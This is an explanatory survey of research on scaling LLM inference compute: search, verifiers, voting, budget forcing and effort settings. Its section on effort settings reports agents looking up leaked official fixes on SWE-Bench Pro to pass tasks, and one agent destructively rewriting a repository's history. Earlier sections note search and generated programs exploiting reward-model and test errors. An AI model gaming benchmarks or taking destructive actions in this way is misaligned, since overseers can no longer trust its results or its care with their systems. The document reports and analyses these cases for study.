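*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), by Snell, Lee and colleagues, is the founding study of how to divide inference compute among these methods. They used PaLM 2-S*, a Google model, and 500 test problems from MATH. They chose mathematics because they expected extra inference compute to help most when a model already has the knowledge it needs and the hard part is reasoning from it.

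The team first tried a process reward model trained on a public set of human judgements of GPT-4's solutions. Even with best-of-N, it was easy to find wrong PaLM answers that this reward model scored highly, probably because PaLM's solutions looked different from GPT-4's. The team then trained a reward model on PaLM's own solutions. PaLM wrote several continuations from each step of a solution, and the share that reached the correct answer became the target score for that step.

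To measure difficulty, Snell and colleagues sampled 2,048 answers to each problem and sorted the problems into five equal bins by the share of correct answers. This measure is specific to the model, and it predicted which method would work more accurately than MATH's own difficulty labels did. Since a real user doesn't know which answers are correct, the team made a second set of bins using the average reward-model score of the same answers.

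They then compared beam search, lookahead search and best-of-N (with weighted voting) at budgets of up to 256 answers. Beam search was clearly ahead at small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew, and it often fell behind best-of-N. Lookahead search generally did worst at the same budget. Some of the solutions that search selected ended in repetitive, empty steps, and others had only one or two steps, which suggests that search was finding solutions the reward model scored too highly.

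The results also depended on difficulty. In the two easiest bins, beam search got worse with larger budgets, but best-of-N did not. The model already solved many of these problems, so further optimisation mostly exploited the reward model's errors. In the third and fourth bins, beam search consistently beat best-of-N because it steered the model towards solutions it rarely found unaided. No method made much progress in the hardest bin.

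Snell and colleagues also studied revision, in which the model sees its earlier attempts and writes a new one. Prompting alone does not make models good at this, so they trained PaLM on sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a correct one. The earlier attempts in these sequences were never correct, and the trained model turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones at the next revision. The system therefore chose an answer from the whole chain of attempts, by voting or with a verifier, instead of submitting the last one. With this selection step, a chain of N revisions scored slightly higher than N independent answers.

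The best plan again varied with difficulty. With 128 answers per problem, the model did best on easy problems with a single long chain, since a first attempt is often nearly right and needs only small corrections. It did best on harder problems with several shorter chains, which gave it more chances to find a different approach.

The team's compute-optimal strategy picks the best method for each difficulty bin and budget. To avoid choosing and testing a method on the same problems, they chose it using one half of each bin and measured its accuracy on the other, then swapped the halves. With a quarter as many answers as best-of-N, the strategy nearly matched its accuracy when using search (16 answers versus 64) and exceeded it when using revisions (64 versus 256). When the team estimated difficulty from reward-model scores, the strategy lost part of its advantage in search at large budgets.

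The fourfold saving does not count the compute used to estimate difficulty. That estimate took 2,048 answers per problem, eight times the largest budget in the experiment, so anyone who did this for each new question would use far more compute than best-of-N. The result shows how much compute a user could save with a low-compute way of recognising difficulty, which Snell and colleagues leave to future work.

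### A larger model or more inference

In the same study, Snell and colleagues tested whether extra inference compute could replace a larger model. They compared their PaLM model with one that had about 14 times as many parameters, and gave both the same total compute for training and inference.

Let D_pre be the number of pretraining tokens, and D_inf the number of tokens the model will generate over its whole period of use if it answers each question once. Training and running the small model takes 6ND_pre + 2ND_inf operations. A model M times as large, trained on the same data, needs M times as much for both. If the small model instead spends the difference on inference, it can multiply its inference compute by a factor m, given by

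6ND_pre + m · 2ND_inf = M(6ND_pre + 2ND_inf)

m = M + 3(M − 1)/R, where R = D_inf/D_pre

The ratio R describes how heavily people will use the model. Snell and colleagues tested three values of R. With M = 14, the formula gives the following allowances.

| R, inference tokens per pretraining token | Answers the small model may draw per question |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 |
| 0.79 | 63 |
| 22 | 16 |

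At low R, the larger model's extra training compute is spread over few questions, so the smaller model is allowed many answers to each. At high R, training is a minor part of total compute, and the allowance approaches 14 answers per question because one answer from the larger model takes as much compute as 14 from the smaller one.

The small model with extra inference generally scored higher on easy and medium problems, or at low R, while the larger model was usually better on the hardest problems, or at high R. The small model almost never solved the hardest problems, so there was rarely a correct answer for the verifier to select or a nearly correct attempt to revise. A larger model is more likely to produce a correct answer.

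Several features of the comparison favour the small model. The larger model gave a single answer, with no voting and no verifier. The team counted the tokens the small model generated but not the reward model's compute. Counting a reward model of the same size would halve the allowances in the table, leaving 8 answers at R = 22. The team also used the correct answers to sort problems by difficulty. Finally, they increased parameters while holding the data fixed, which is not how Hoffmann and colleagues recommend dividing a larger training budget, so the same compute could probably have produced a better large model. The conclusion that extra training works better on the hardest questions is therefore more reliable than the conclusion that extra inference works better on the easier ones.

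### Small models with large verifiers

Wu and colleagues compared models of different sizes at equal inference compute, without counting training compute. They trained Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters on school arithmetic and tested them with weighted voting. Small models were the most accurate at small inference budgets, but their accuracy levelled off as the budget grew, and larger models overtook them. The fitted relationship between inference compute C and the best model size N is log₁₀ C = 1.19 log₁₀ N + 2.03, so a model ten times as large becomes best when the budget is about 15 times as large.

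They also introduced a search method, REBASE. At each step, the reward model scores all partial solutions, and REBASE gives each one a number of continuations proportional to exp(score/0.1). If two partial solutions have scores of 0.9 and 0.7 and the budget is 16 continuations, the better one gets 14 and the other gets 2. REBASE beat independent sampling at every budget on MATH-500, mainly by doing better on the harder problems. Monte Carlo tree search did worse than independent sampling.

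From these experiments, Wu and colleagues concluded that the 7-billion-parameter version of Llemma, a mathematics model, could match the 34-billion version with about half the compute. But every experiment with a reward model used one with 34 billion parameters, and the published FLOP figures exclude its compute. The last column below adds that compute, assuming the reward model reads each generated token once.

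| Model and method | Answers | MATH-500 | Generation only, 10¹² FLOP | With reward model, 10¹² FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, majority voting | 32 | 41.0% | 125 | 125 |
| 34B, majority voting | 8 | 39.9% | 152 | 152 |
| 7B, weighted voting | 32 | 43.5% | 125 | 734 |
| 34B, weighted voting | 8 | 41.0% | 152 | 305 |
| 7B, REBASE | 32 | 46.8% | 148 | 867 |
| 34B, REBASE | 8 | 42.9% | 177 | 354 |
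| 34B, REBASE | 32 | 49.2% | 708 | 1,416 |

If only generation compute is counted, the small model with REBASE scores almost 4 points higher than the large model at a similar budget. If the reward model's compute is included, the small model's 46.8% falls almost exactly on a log-linear curve between the large model's two results, so the advantage disappears. Majority voting allows a cleaner comparison because it needs no reward model. With majority voting, the small model is about 1 point ahead on MATH-500, but on GSM8K, a school-arithmetic test, it scores 80.0% against the large model's 84.3%. Including the reward model's compute doesn't remove REBASE's advantage over independent sampling, since both methods use the same reward model.

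Liu and colleagues found that a small model with guided search can outscore a much larger model that answers once. They tested models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters with seven process reward models, and reported the best combination of reward model and search method for each generating model. On MATH-500, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters scored 26.0% with one answer, 39.0% with majority voting, and 72.2% with guided selection from a budget of 512 answers. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters scored 71.4% with one answer. But on the 2024 AIME, the small model scored 10.0% and the large one 23.3%, or 3 and 7 questions out of 30. A 3-billion-parameter Llama beat the large model on both tests, with 75.6% on MATH-500 and 30.0% on AIME.

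How well guided search works depends heavily on the reward model. With some reward models, guided search for Llama 3.1 8B did worse than a simple majority vote, while with others it improved steadily as the budget grew. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 88.0% on MATH-500 with a 7-billion-parameter reward model and 91.0% with a 72-billion-parameter one. The larger reward model uses about ten times as much compute per token as the model that writes the answers.

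Liu and colleagues put inference compute at 3.07 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for the 3-billion-parameter Llama and 4.25 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for the 405-billion-parameter Llama. These figures appear to leave out the reward model. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model included, the small system would use about 2.4 times the large model's inference compute, and with a 72-billion-parameter one, about 18 times. The small model still needed only 1/225 as much pretraining compute, but that figure also excludes the compute used to train the reward model.

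The large Llama also gave only one answer. Results for the Qwen2.5 family show what happens when large models get the same help.

| Qwen2.5 model | One answer | Majority voting | Best guided method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 31.6% | 47.2% | 76.4% |
| 7B | 76.8% | 83.6% | 91.0% |
| 72B | 83.8% | 87.2% | 91.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model with guidance easily beats the 72-billion model's single answer, but scores slightly below the 72-billion model with guidance. Large models gain less on MATH-500 partly because they have little room left to improve. The experiments show that a strong verifier can make up for a large difference in generator size on problems of this difficulty. They don't show that a 1-billion-parameter model can match a 405-billion one on its own, because the smaller model relies on a verifier that may be far larger than it is.

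Liu and colleagues confirmed that the best method depends on the model as well as the problem. Models below 7 billion parameters did best with best-of-N on easy problems and beam search on harder ones, while at 72 billion parameters best-of-N was best at every difficulty. The study defines difficulty by fixed ranges of success rate rather than by dividing problems into equal-sized groups. Qwen2.5-72B solves 76% of MATH-500 problems more than 80% of the time, so dividing the problems into fifths would label many easy ones as hard.

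### Verifiers that accept wrong answers

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, argue that repeated sampling has a ceiling whenever the verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers. They studied systems that keep writing programs until one passes the tests from HumanEval or a similar benchmark, MBPP, and then checked the accepted programs with the much longer test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+. In one task, a program had to return the positive numbers in a list. One model's program also dropped the digits after the decimal point, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

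Iyengar gives an exact formula for such systems. Suppose each attempt is correct with probability p, and the verifier accepts correct answers with probability t and wrong ones with probability f. An attempt is then both correct and accepted with probability a = pt, and accepted at all with probability s = pt + (1 − p)f. If the system submits a random accepted answer, or none if the verifier rejects them all, then after n attempts

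selected accuracy = (a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ)

The first factor is the verifier's precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, which does not change with more attempts. The second is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer, which approaches 1 as attempts increase. Their product therefore approaches the verifier's precision. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) derives the same limit for a system that samples until the verifier accepts an answer.

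Stroebl and colleagues estimate that about 58% of HumanEval tasks are easy for Llama 3.1 8B, with p = 0.87, and 42% are hard, with p = 0.13. They also estimate that the tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. With these estimates, Iyengar's formula gives the following results.

| Attempts | Coverage | Selected accuracy | Wrong program submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 56% | 11% |
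| 2 | 67% | 64% | 17% |
| 5 | 79% | 70% | 25% |
| 10 | 90% | 71% | 28% |
| 100 | 100% | 72% | 28% |

The cap depends on the generating model even when the tests stay the same. A model with twice the success rate on the hard tasks would have a cap of about 80%, because it would produce fewer wrong answers that could pass the tests. In the experiments, weaker models consistently had lower caps. Several had caps below the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, so they could not match that accuracy at any inference budget.

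If a wrong program does harm, it may be best to stop early. In the example above, if a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, two attempts give the best result on average. The team found that with four times that harm, five or fewer attempts were best for all four models they tested, even if compute was free. With greater harm still, it was sometimes best not to try at all. These results depend on the assumed amount of harm, which the team did not measure in any real application.

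The objection does not apply to proof checkers, which accept only valid proofs. Better tests would also raise the cap. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval+ tasks, less than 90% of the accepted programs were correct. A verifier that rejects some correct answers is a smaller problem, since the system can usually draw more attempts until the verifier accepts one.

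Wrongly accepted answers also reduce accuracy less when the model makes fewer attempts. Iyengar proves that they lower selected accuracy by at most n × f, where n is the number of attempts and f is the rate at which the verifier accepts wrong answers, averaged over tasks. If a verifier accepts one wrong answer in a thousand, 100 attempts lose at most 10 percentage points. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found in human checks that an accepted answer was more likely to be a false positive when it came after many attempts. Answers accepted late tend to come from hard questions, on which the model produces many wrong answers for every correct one.

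Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weaker models have low caps because they write fragile programs that exploit gaps in the tests. However, Iyengar later found on three coding benchmarks that a wrong program was more likely to pass if it came from a stronger model. Stronger models can still have higher caps because they write far fewer wrong programs, so most of their programs that pass are correct.

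### Comparing verifiers with voting

Voting takes almost no extra compute, so it is the natural baseline for any verifier. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared selection methods on the same four answers per problem from small open models. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the four, was 6, 12 and 18 points above the accuracy of voting on GSM8K, MATH-500 and JEEBench (a set of questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam), respectively. When the four answers disagreed, a checking model examined the reasoning behind each distinct answer without seeing the votes.

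| Change from majority voting, in points | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model checks, using a fixed form | +5.0 | +5.9 | +3.5 |
| Stronger model checks, reasoning freely | +5.6 | +9.6 | +12.7 |
| Model checks its own answers, using the form | −3.3 | −2.3 | −2.2 |

The models accepted their own wrong solutions as correct far too often. Agrawal and colleagues explain the losses with a rule for when a checker should overturn a vote. Suppose an answer with three votes is right 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1) and an answer with one vote is right 20% of the time (odds of 1 to 4). To justify overturning the vote, the checker's evidence for the minority answer must be at least 16 times as likely for a correct answer as for a wrong one. A checker with weaker evidence replaces right answers with wrong ones more often than the reverse.

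Checking with the form added 44%, 83% and 100% to the compute for the four answers on the three benchmarks. The stronger checker had also helped to build part of the test set, which contained only altered problems that it had solved correctly. On the original problems, its gains with the form were 3.8, 6.7 and 2.8 points. A more basic problem is that a stronger model might do just as well by answering the question itself. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study of questions about long videos, points out that the usual comparisons mix the benefit of selection with the verifier's own skill at the task.

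Using more judges doesn't necessarily help. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500 fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. Suppose half of all candidates are correct, and each judge accepts a correct one 90% of the time. Of the wrong candidates, 30% are deceptive and fool each judge 60% of the time, while the rest fool each judge 5% of the time. Then 81% of the answers that a single judge accepts are correct. A very large panel deciding by majority accepts all the correct answers but also all the deceptive ones, so only 77% of the answers it accepts are correct. Iyengar found conditions for such a drop with real judges on MATH-500 but not on GPQA.

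A fixed inference budget must also be divided between writing answers and checking them. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) studies this division for verifiers that write out their reasoning, and counts the compute used for both tasks. Its fitted rule is that the number of answers should grow as C^0.57 and the number of checks per answer as C^0.39, where C is the inference budget. With ten times the compute, that means about 3.7 times as many answers and about 2.5 times as many checks per answer.

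No such rule seems to work everywhere. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, generated over 30 billion tokens with eight open models on four reasoning datasets and found that no method was always best. Iyengar tested several fixed rules on mathematics, science and programming tasks, including one adapted from the exponents above, and each fell at least 2.5 points short of the best allocation in some setting. Iyengar instead proposes measuring the model's success rates and the verifier's errors on a small set of questions with known answers, then using the formula to choose the number of answers and checks. On new questions from the same benchmarks, this method came within 0.8 points of the best allocation.

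## Longer reasoning: budget forcing and effort settings

A model can also use its inference compute on one long answer instead of many short ones. Longer reasoning usually raises accuracy, but the gain varies widely between models and tasks, and on some tasks accuracy falls.

### Why longer reasoning can help

A model does about the same amount of computation for each token, however hard the question is. If it answers immediately, it has to find the whole solution while producing the few tokens of the answer. Reasoning lets it divide the work into steps, because each new token can draw on results the model has already written.

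*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang et al., 2025) includes an example from AIME. Two players take turns removing 1 or 4 counters from a stack, and whoever takes the last one wins. The problem is to count the stack sizes from 1 to 2024 that let the second player force a win. The model starts with the smallest stacks. The player to move loses with n counters if stacks of n − 1 and n − 4 are both winning, so each line of the solution depends on earlier lines. From the first losing stacks (0, 2, 5, 7, 10, 12 and so on), the model infers that they all have the form 5m or 5m + 2, and it counts 404 + 405 = 809 of them in that range. Longer reasoning also leaves room to check a result, or to backtrack from an approach that isn't working and try another.

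*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) describes reasoning as a directed stochastic skill search. In this theory, training gives a model a network of connected skills, and reasoning is a partly random walk through that network towards the skills a question requires. The theory reproduces the log-linear rise of accuracy with inference compute.

A simplified version shows how such a rise can come about. Suppose a question requires m skills in order, and each step of reasoning completes the next one with probability p. The model solves the question within T steps if at least m of them succeed:

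P(solved) = Σ C(T, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(T − j), summed over j from m to T

For m = 1 this is the formula for repeated sampling, 1 − (1 − p)^T. For m = 10 and p = 0.5, the chance is 0.1% after 10 steps, 59% after 20 and 98% after 30. The chance of solving a single question therefore rises from near 0 to near 100% within a narrow range around m/p steps.

Accuracy on a benchmark improves more gradually because its questions need different numbers of steps. If equal fifths of the questions typically need 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320 steps, each doubling of the reasoning length adds about 20 points, which gives a log-linear curve. More training would raise p, and doubling p halves the typical number of steps for every question, which shifts the whole curve to the left. But any process with the same spread of difficulty would give the same curve, so a log-linear curve is not in itself evidence that models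 search through skills.

### Why longer reasoning can hurt

In this calculation, a wasted step only uses extra tokens, but a real model can also change a correct answer to a wrong one. Suppose that each extra check corrects a wrong answer 20% of the time and spoils a right one 5% of the time. Accuracy then moves towards 0.20/(0.20 + 0.05) = 80%, where corrections and losses balance. On hard questions, where the model starts at 50%, accuracy rises to 58% after one check and 73% after five. On easy questions, where it starts at 95%, accuracy falls to 91% after one check and 84% after five.

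The rate of spoiled answers can be much higher than 5%. It was 38% for the revision model that Snell and colleagues trained. A model that reasons at length can also get stuck in a loop, or fill its context window (the most text it can process at once) before it reaches an answer.

### Budget forcing

Muennighoff and colleagues wanted the simplest method that would reproduce the rising curve OpenAI had published for its reasoning model o1. They started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics and science. Google's Gemini Flash Thinking wrote a reasoning trace (the text of its reasoning) and an answer for each question.

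They then cut this collection to 1,000 examples. They first removed questions that had technical faults or that a Qwen model with 7 billion or 32 billion parameters could already answer, which left 24,496. They chose the 1,000 from these, drawing on 50 subject areas and favouring questions with long traces. They then fine-tuned Qwen on the 1,000 examples, continuing its training so that it would imitate the traces.

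The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about 7 chip-hours, a negligible addition to the model's training compute. That figure excludes the compute that went into Gemini, which generated the reasoning. The fine-tuned model, s1-32B, answered 50.0% of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME correctly, compared with 26.7% for the original Qwen model. Fine-tuning on 1,000 randomly chosen examples instead gave a score of 36.7%. Using the full collection took 394 chip-hours and raised the score to 53.3%, one problem more than with the selected 1,000. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that pretraining had already taught the model to reason and that the fine-tuning only activated the ability.

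Budget forcing controls how long the model reasons, without further training. The model normally ends its reasoning by producing a special marker, then writes its answer.

- To shorten the reasoning, a program counts the tokens. At the limit it inserts the marker itself, followed by the words "Final Answer:", and the model has to give the best answer it has.
- To lengthen the reasoning, the program deletes the marker when the model produces it and adds the word "Wait". The model continues from there, often by checking what it has written.

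In one example, the model counts the letter r in "raspberry", reaches 2 and tries to stop. After the added "Wait" it rereads the question, counts again and gets 3.

With budget forcing, s1-32B's score on AIME rose from 50.0% to 56.7% (15 to 17 problems). Its score rose from 92.6% to 93.0% on MATH-500 and from 56.6% to 59.6% on GPQA Diamond. The AIME gain levelled off after six continuations, and suppressing the end-of-thinking marker too often sent the model into repetitive loops. The choice of appended word made little measurable difference. After two continuations, "Wait" gave 53.3% on AIME, while "Hmm", "Alternatively" and no word gave 50.0%, a difference of one problem.

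Most of the published curve therefore comes from cutting the reasoning short. Forcing the model to continue extends the curve only slightly, and on AIME the extension comes from two test problems. The experiment clearly shows that a model loses accuracy when it can't reason for long enough, but it is much weaker evidence that a model gains accuracy by reasoning past the point where it would stop on its own.

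Running 16 attempts in parallel with REBASE, the guided search from Wu and colleagues, raised accuracy more than lengthening a single trace did. The token counts in that comparison exclude the reward model's compute. Asking for up to 512 steps in a single trace made the model overflow its context window on 12 of the 30 problems, and accuracy dropped sharply.

### Cutting off, asking and training

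Budget forcing changes the length of the reasoning from outside the model, but a user can instead ask for a certain length in the prompt. Muennighoff and colleagues compared several versions on AIME, each at up to five different lengths.

| Method | Runs within the limit | Accuracy as length grew | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget forcing | 5 of 5 | Rose | 56.7% |
| Ask for a number of tokens | 2 of 5 | Fell | 40.0% |
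| The same, with a cut-off | 5 of 5 | Rose | 40.0% |
| Ask for a number of steps | 3 of 5 | Rose slightly | 36.7% |
| Ask for short or long reasoning | 1 of 2 | Rose | 36.7% |
| Redraw until the trace is short enough | 5 of 5 | Fell | 40.0% |

The model couldn't reliably count its own tokens, even after training to do so. When asked for fewer steps, it wrote longer ones, so the total length hardly changed. A general request to think for a long time produced longer and more accurate reasoning. But every method that used instructions to control length scored below the 50.0% that the model reached without them.

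In the last row, the team resampled traces until every one was under a length limit. The tightest limit, 3,500 tokens, took an average of 655 attempts per problem, and the loosest, 16,000 tokens, took one. Accuracy fell as the limit rose. Muennighoff and colleagues think this is because traces tend to be short when the model finds the right approach immediately, and long when it makes mistakes and backtracks. Long traces can therefore be less accurate than short ones even if extra reasoning does no harm. To measure the effect of length, researchers have to set it themselves instead of selecting traces by length.

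Developers can also train a model to reason at different lengths. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon et al., 2026) lists several methods behind the effort settings of current models. Because the methods differ, "high" means something different for each model. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to respond to the effort level named in their instructions. Moonshot reduced Kimi K3's reward during reinforcement learning when the model exceeded a token budget for the problem. Thinking Machines Lab penalized every token Inkling produced and varied the penalty with the effort setting. Qwen3 instead interrupts the reasoning, as budget forcing does.

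A per-token penalty encourages a model to stop when more reasoning is no longer worthwhile. If a correct answer earns 1 point and the model loses 0.01 points for every 1,000 tokens, another 1,000 tokens increase the expected score only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than one percentage point. A higher effort setting lowers the penalty, so the model keeps reasoning for smaller gains.

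These differences affect the shape of the curve. A cut-off interrupts a model partway through a longer solution, so the resulting score probably understates what the model could do if it had planned a short one. A model trained to follow an effort setting can choose a quicker method from the start. Training also explains why a request can work for OpenAI's gpt-oss models, whose AIME scores rose steeply with effort, and fail for s1-32B. But this training rewards average results, and as Sun and colleagues point out, a higher setting may still do worse on some questions.

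### Tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer. They found almost none among standard arithmetic benchmarks, so they built their own tasks and tested nine reasoning models from 2025 on them.

In the simplest task, the model reads that someone has, say, an apple and an orange, and must give the number of fruits. The answer is always 2, but up to five irrelevant probability statements or pieces of computer code appear between the description and the question. A controlled experiment varied the amount of reasoning requested. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but with longer reasoning its accuracy fell to about 85–90% with the probability statements and about 80% with the code. In its reasoning traces, the model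 considered the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant details. OpenAI's o3 remained stable with the probability statements and improved with the code.

The team also ran a "natural" experiment without length instructions, drawing five answers to each question and comparing the shortest with the longest. On questions with five distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% for the shortest answers to 30% for the longest, although it had not fallen in the controlled experiment. This comparison has the same problem that Muennighoff and colleagues found when they redrew traces, because the longest of five answers is probably the one in which the model's reasoning went wrong.

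Results on logic puzzles support that interpretation. When the team set the amount of reasoning, accuracy rose with length for at least three of the nine models and showed no clear trend for five. When they ranked answers by natural length, accuracy fell as length increased for at least seven. The controlled results for Claude Opus 4 are therefore the stronger evidence that longer reasoning can reduce accuracy.

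In another task, models predicted students' grades from data on their habits. With longer reasoning, several models switched from relying on a sensible factor to relying on a plausible but misleading one. A few worked examples in the prompt largely corrected this. Longer reasoning can lead a model to use information it should ignore, but these tasks were designed to produce that effect.

### Effort settings on ordinary benchmarks

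Sun and colleagues tested eight models on AIME, GPQA Diamond and two benchmarks for agents, which are models that act through tools over many steps. The agent benchmarks were Terminal-Bench, which has 89 command-line tasks, and a 44-task sample of SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of repairs to real software projects. The team varied each model's effort while keeping the tasks, prompts and agent software fixed. In the selected results below, "Top" means extra-high effort (xhigh) for the GPT models and max for the others.

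| Model and benchmark | No reasoning | Low | Medium | High | Top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna, AIME | 25.3% | 75.7% | 85.3% | 94.7% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, AIME | 55.3% | 96.7% | 97.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| GPT-5.6-luna, Terminal-Bench | 39.3% | 49.4% | 52.8% | 62.9% | 70.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Terminal-Bench | 66.3% | 76.4% | 76.4% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Inkling, Terminal-Bench | 42.7% | 31.5% | 29.2% | 36.0% | 37.1% |

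On AIME, most of the gain comes from turning reasoning on. GPT-5.6-sol has only three points left to gain above low effort, while the weaker GPT-5.6-luna gains 21. The pattern is less regular on Terminal-Bench, where Inkling does best with no reasoning.

GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 Terminal-Bench tasks at high effort and 73 at xhigh. At xhigh, it solved five tasks it had failed at high effort but failed eight it had solved. This is weak evidence that the extra effort hurt performance, because each task had only one run per setting. If the extra effort made no difference to those 13 tasks, a split at least as uneven as eight to five would still occur 58% of the time.

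Such reversals are common even when a model's chance of success is the same at both settings. A model with an 80% chance of solving a task at each setting will succeed at the lower one and fail at the higher one 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of the time. Sun and colleagues also analysed DeepSWE, a set of 113 long software tasks with four published runs per setting. They counted a task as lost only if all four runs at the higher setting failed. Claude Sonnet 5 still lost 12 tasks and gained 7 between high and xhigh. The researchers report that these reversals occur at rates comparable to chance and do not treat them as proof that effort made any particular task harder.

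The increase in cost is much clearer. Sun and colleagues compared settings on the tasks that a model solved at every level, where extra effort cannot add any successes. The highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. For GPT-5.6-sol on SWE-Bench Pro, the average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at xhigh. The agent also called the model more often, 28.4 times per task instead of 14.7, and on each call the model had to read the growing record of its work. Turning reasoning off doesn't always save money, because the agent may then make more calls. On one set of tasks, GPT-5.6-luna cost 4.6 times as much without reasoning as at low effort, and made 21.5 calls instead of 5.4.

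### When effort helps a model find the answer key

Part of the large apparent gain from higher effort on SWE-Bench Pro seems to have come from looking up answers. The software projects came with their full history, which sometimes included the official fix. GPT-5.6-sol looked up that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at xhigh. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, GPT-5.6-sol's score at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

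At low effort, its score fell only from 61.4% to 59.1%, so the benefit of higher effort disappeared in the corrected version. The table shows the change from each model's lowest setting with reasoning to its highest.

| Model | Original, in points | Corrected, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | +45.5 | +9.1 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | +15.9 | +11.4 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | +15.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.0 | −6.8 |
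| GLM-5.2 | +4.5 | −11.4 |
| Inkling | +47.7 | +29.5 |
| Kimi K3 | +27.3 | +15.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +25.0 | +18.2 |

The average gain falls from 26 points to 8. With 44 tasks and a single run of each, the figures for individual models are rough, but every model scored lower in the corrected version at its top effort setting. The scoring also penalizes high effort, since a correct repair that cost more than $5 counted as a failure. Even so, accuracy can evidently rise with inference compute because a model has more time to find a leaked answer.

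Agents also checked their work more at higher effort. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 solved at both its lowest and highest tested settings, the average number of checking steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3. The checks don't always cover what the benchmark tests. On a task that involved cleaning a code repository, GLM-5.2 passed in its run at lower effort. At maximum effort, it checked more but failed because it also rewrote the repository's history, deleting something the task required it to keep.

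Since effort matters on some tasks and not on others, Sun and colleagues tried choosing the effort setting for each task. Models asked to pick their own setting from the task description did no better overall than a random choice. Sun and colleagues also tried starting at the lowest setting and retrying at the highest only if an outside check found the result wrong. For every model on all four benchmarks, this matched or beat always using the highest setting, and on AIME it cost 25% less for the median model.

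Part of that success comes from having a second attempt. On DeepSWE, two low-effort attempts by GPT-5.6-sol solved 59.6% of tasks for $1.69 each. A low-effort attempt followed by one at xhigh solved 76.8% for $3.80, and two xhigh attempts solved 79.9% for $6.04. The method also requires a reliable verifier, which many real tasks lack.

### Newer models and harder tasks

*Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect from higher effort. The benchmark has 210 tasks, such as finding fraudulent accounts or forecasting costs, based on the records of a simulated food-delivery company. Each task is scored out of 100 with partial credit, so the averages below are not percentages of tasks solved.

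| Model | Low | Medium | High | Extra-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32.6 | 49.6 | 55.5 | 59.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 33.3 | 45.1 | 47.6 | 51.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 19.5 | 25.4 | 40.3 | 51.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11.3 | 11.7 | 14.2 | 17.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.3 | 26.9 | 26.2 | not offered |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 16.7 | 20.2 | 19.7 | 20.7 |

GPT-6 Astra gained 18.5 points between low and extra-high effort, and Claude Opus 5.5 gained 26.9. Both had far more room to improve than GPT-5.6-sol had on AIME. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Muse Spark dropped slightly, well within the margin of error, and the team does not attribute these drops to effort. The team ran each task once per setting.

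Claude Sonnet 5 gained 6 points from low to extra-high effort, while its successor, Sonnet 5.5, gained 32. The benefit of more inference compute therefore depends heavily on how the model was trained. Anthropic doesn't publish the models' training compute and may also have changed what the effort settings do, so the share of the difference that comes from training compute is unknown.

In *Bench the Weights*, Faro, Lopardo and colleagues (2026) compared effort settings for seven models and found no consistent effect on scores. The agents had to repair small neural networks in which another agent had hidden faults, and their score was the share of lost performance they recovered. They had 25 minutes and could run the damaged network up to 50 times. The comparison covered nine of the 42 problems, with two trials each.

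| Model | Low | Medium | High | Extra-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 49% | 35% | 46% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 33% | 37% | 31% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28% | 23% | 29% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 12% | 12% | 20% | 24% |

Most of these differences are no larger than the noise. Gemini 4 Neon still did better at medium effort than at extra-high across all 42 problems, with 37% recovered compared with 28%, although it fully repaired slightly fewer networks at medium effort (22 of 84 trials compared with 24).

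Under a time limit, a model that thinks longer before each action has less time for further actions, so higher effort may only redistribute a fixed amount of work. Extending the limit had a much larger effect than raising effort. With 5, 25 and 120 minutes, Neon recovered 11%, 25% and 83% on the nine problems, and Claude Opus 5.5 recovered 14%, 27% and 58%. The two-hour trials allowed 1,000 runs of the network, but Neon used a median of 93, so Faro and colleagues conclude that time was the main constraint.

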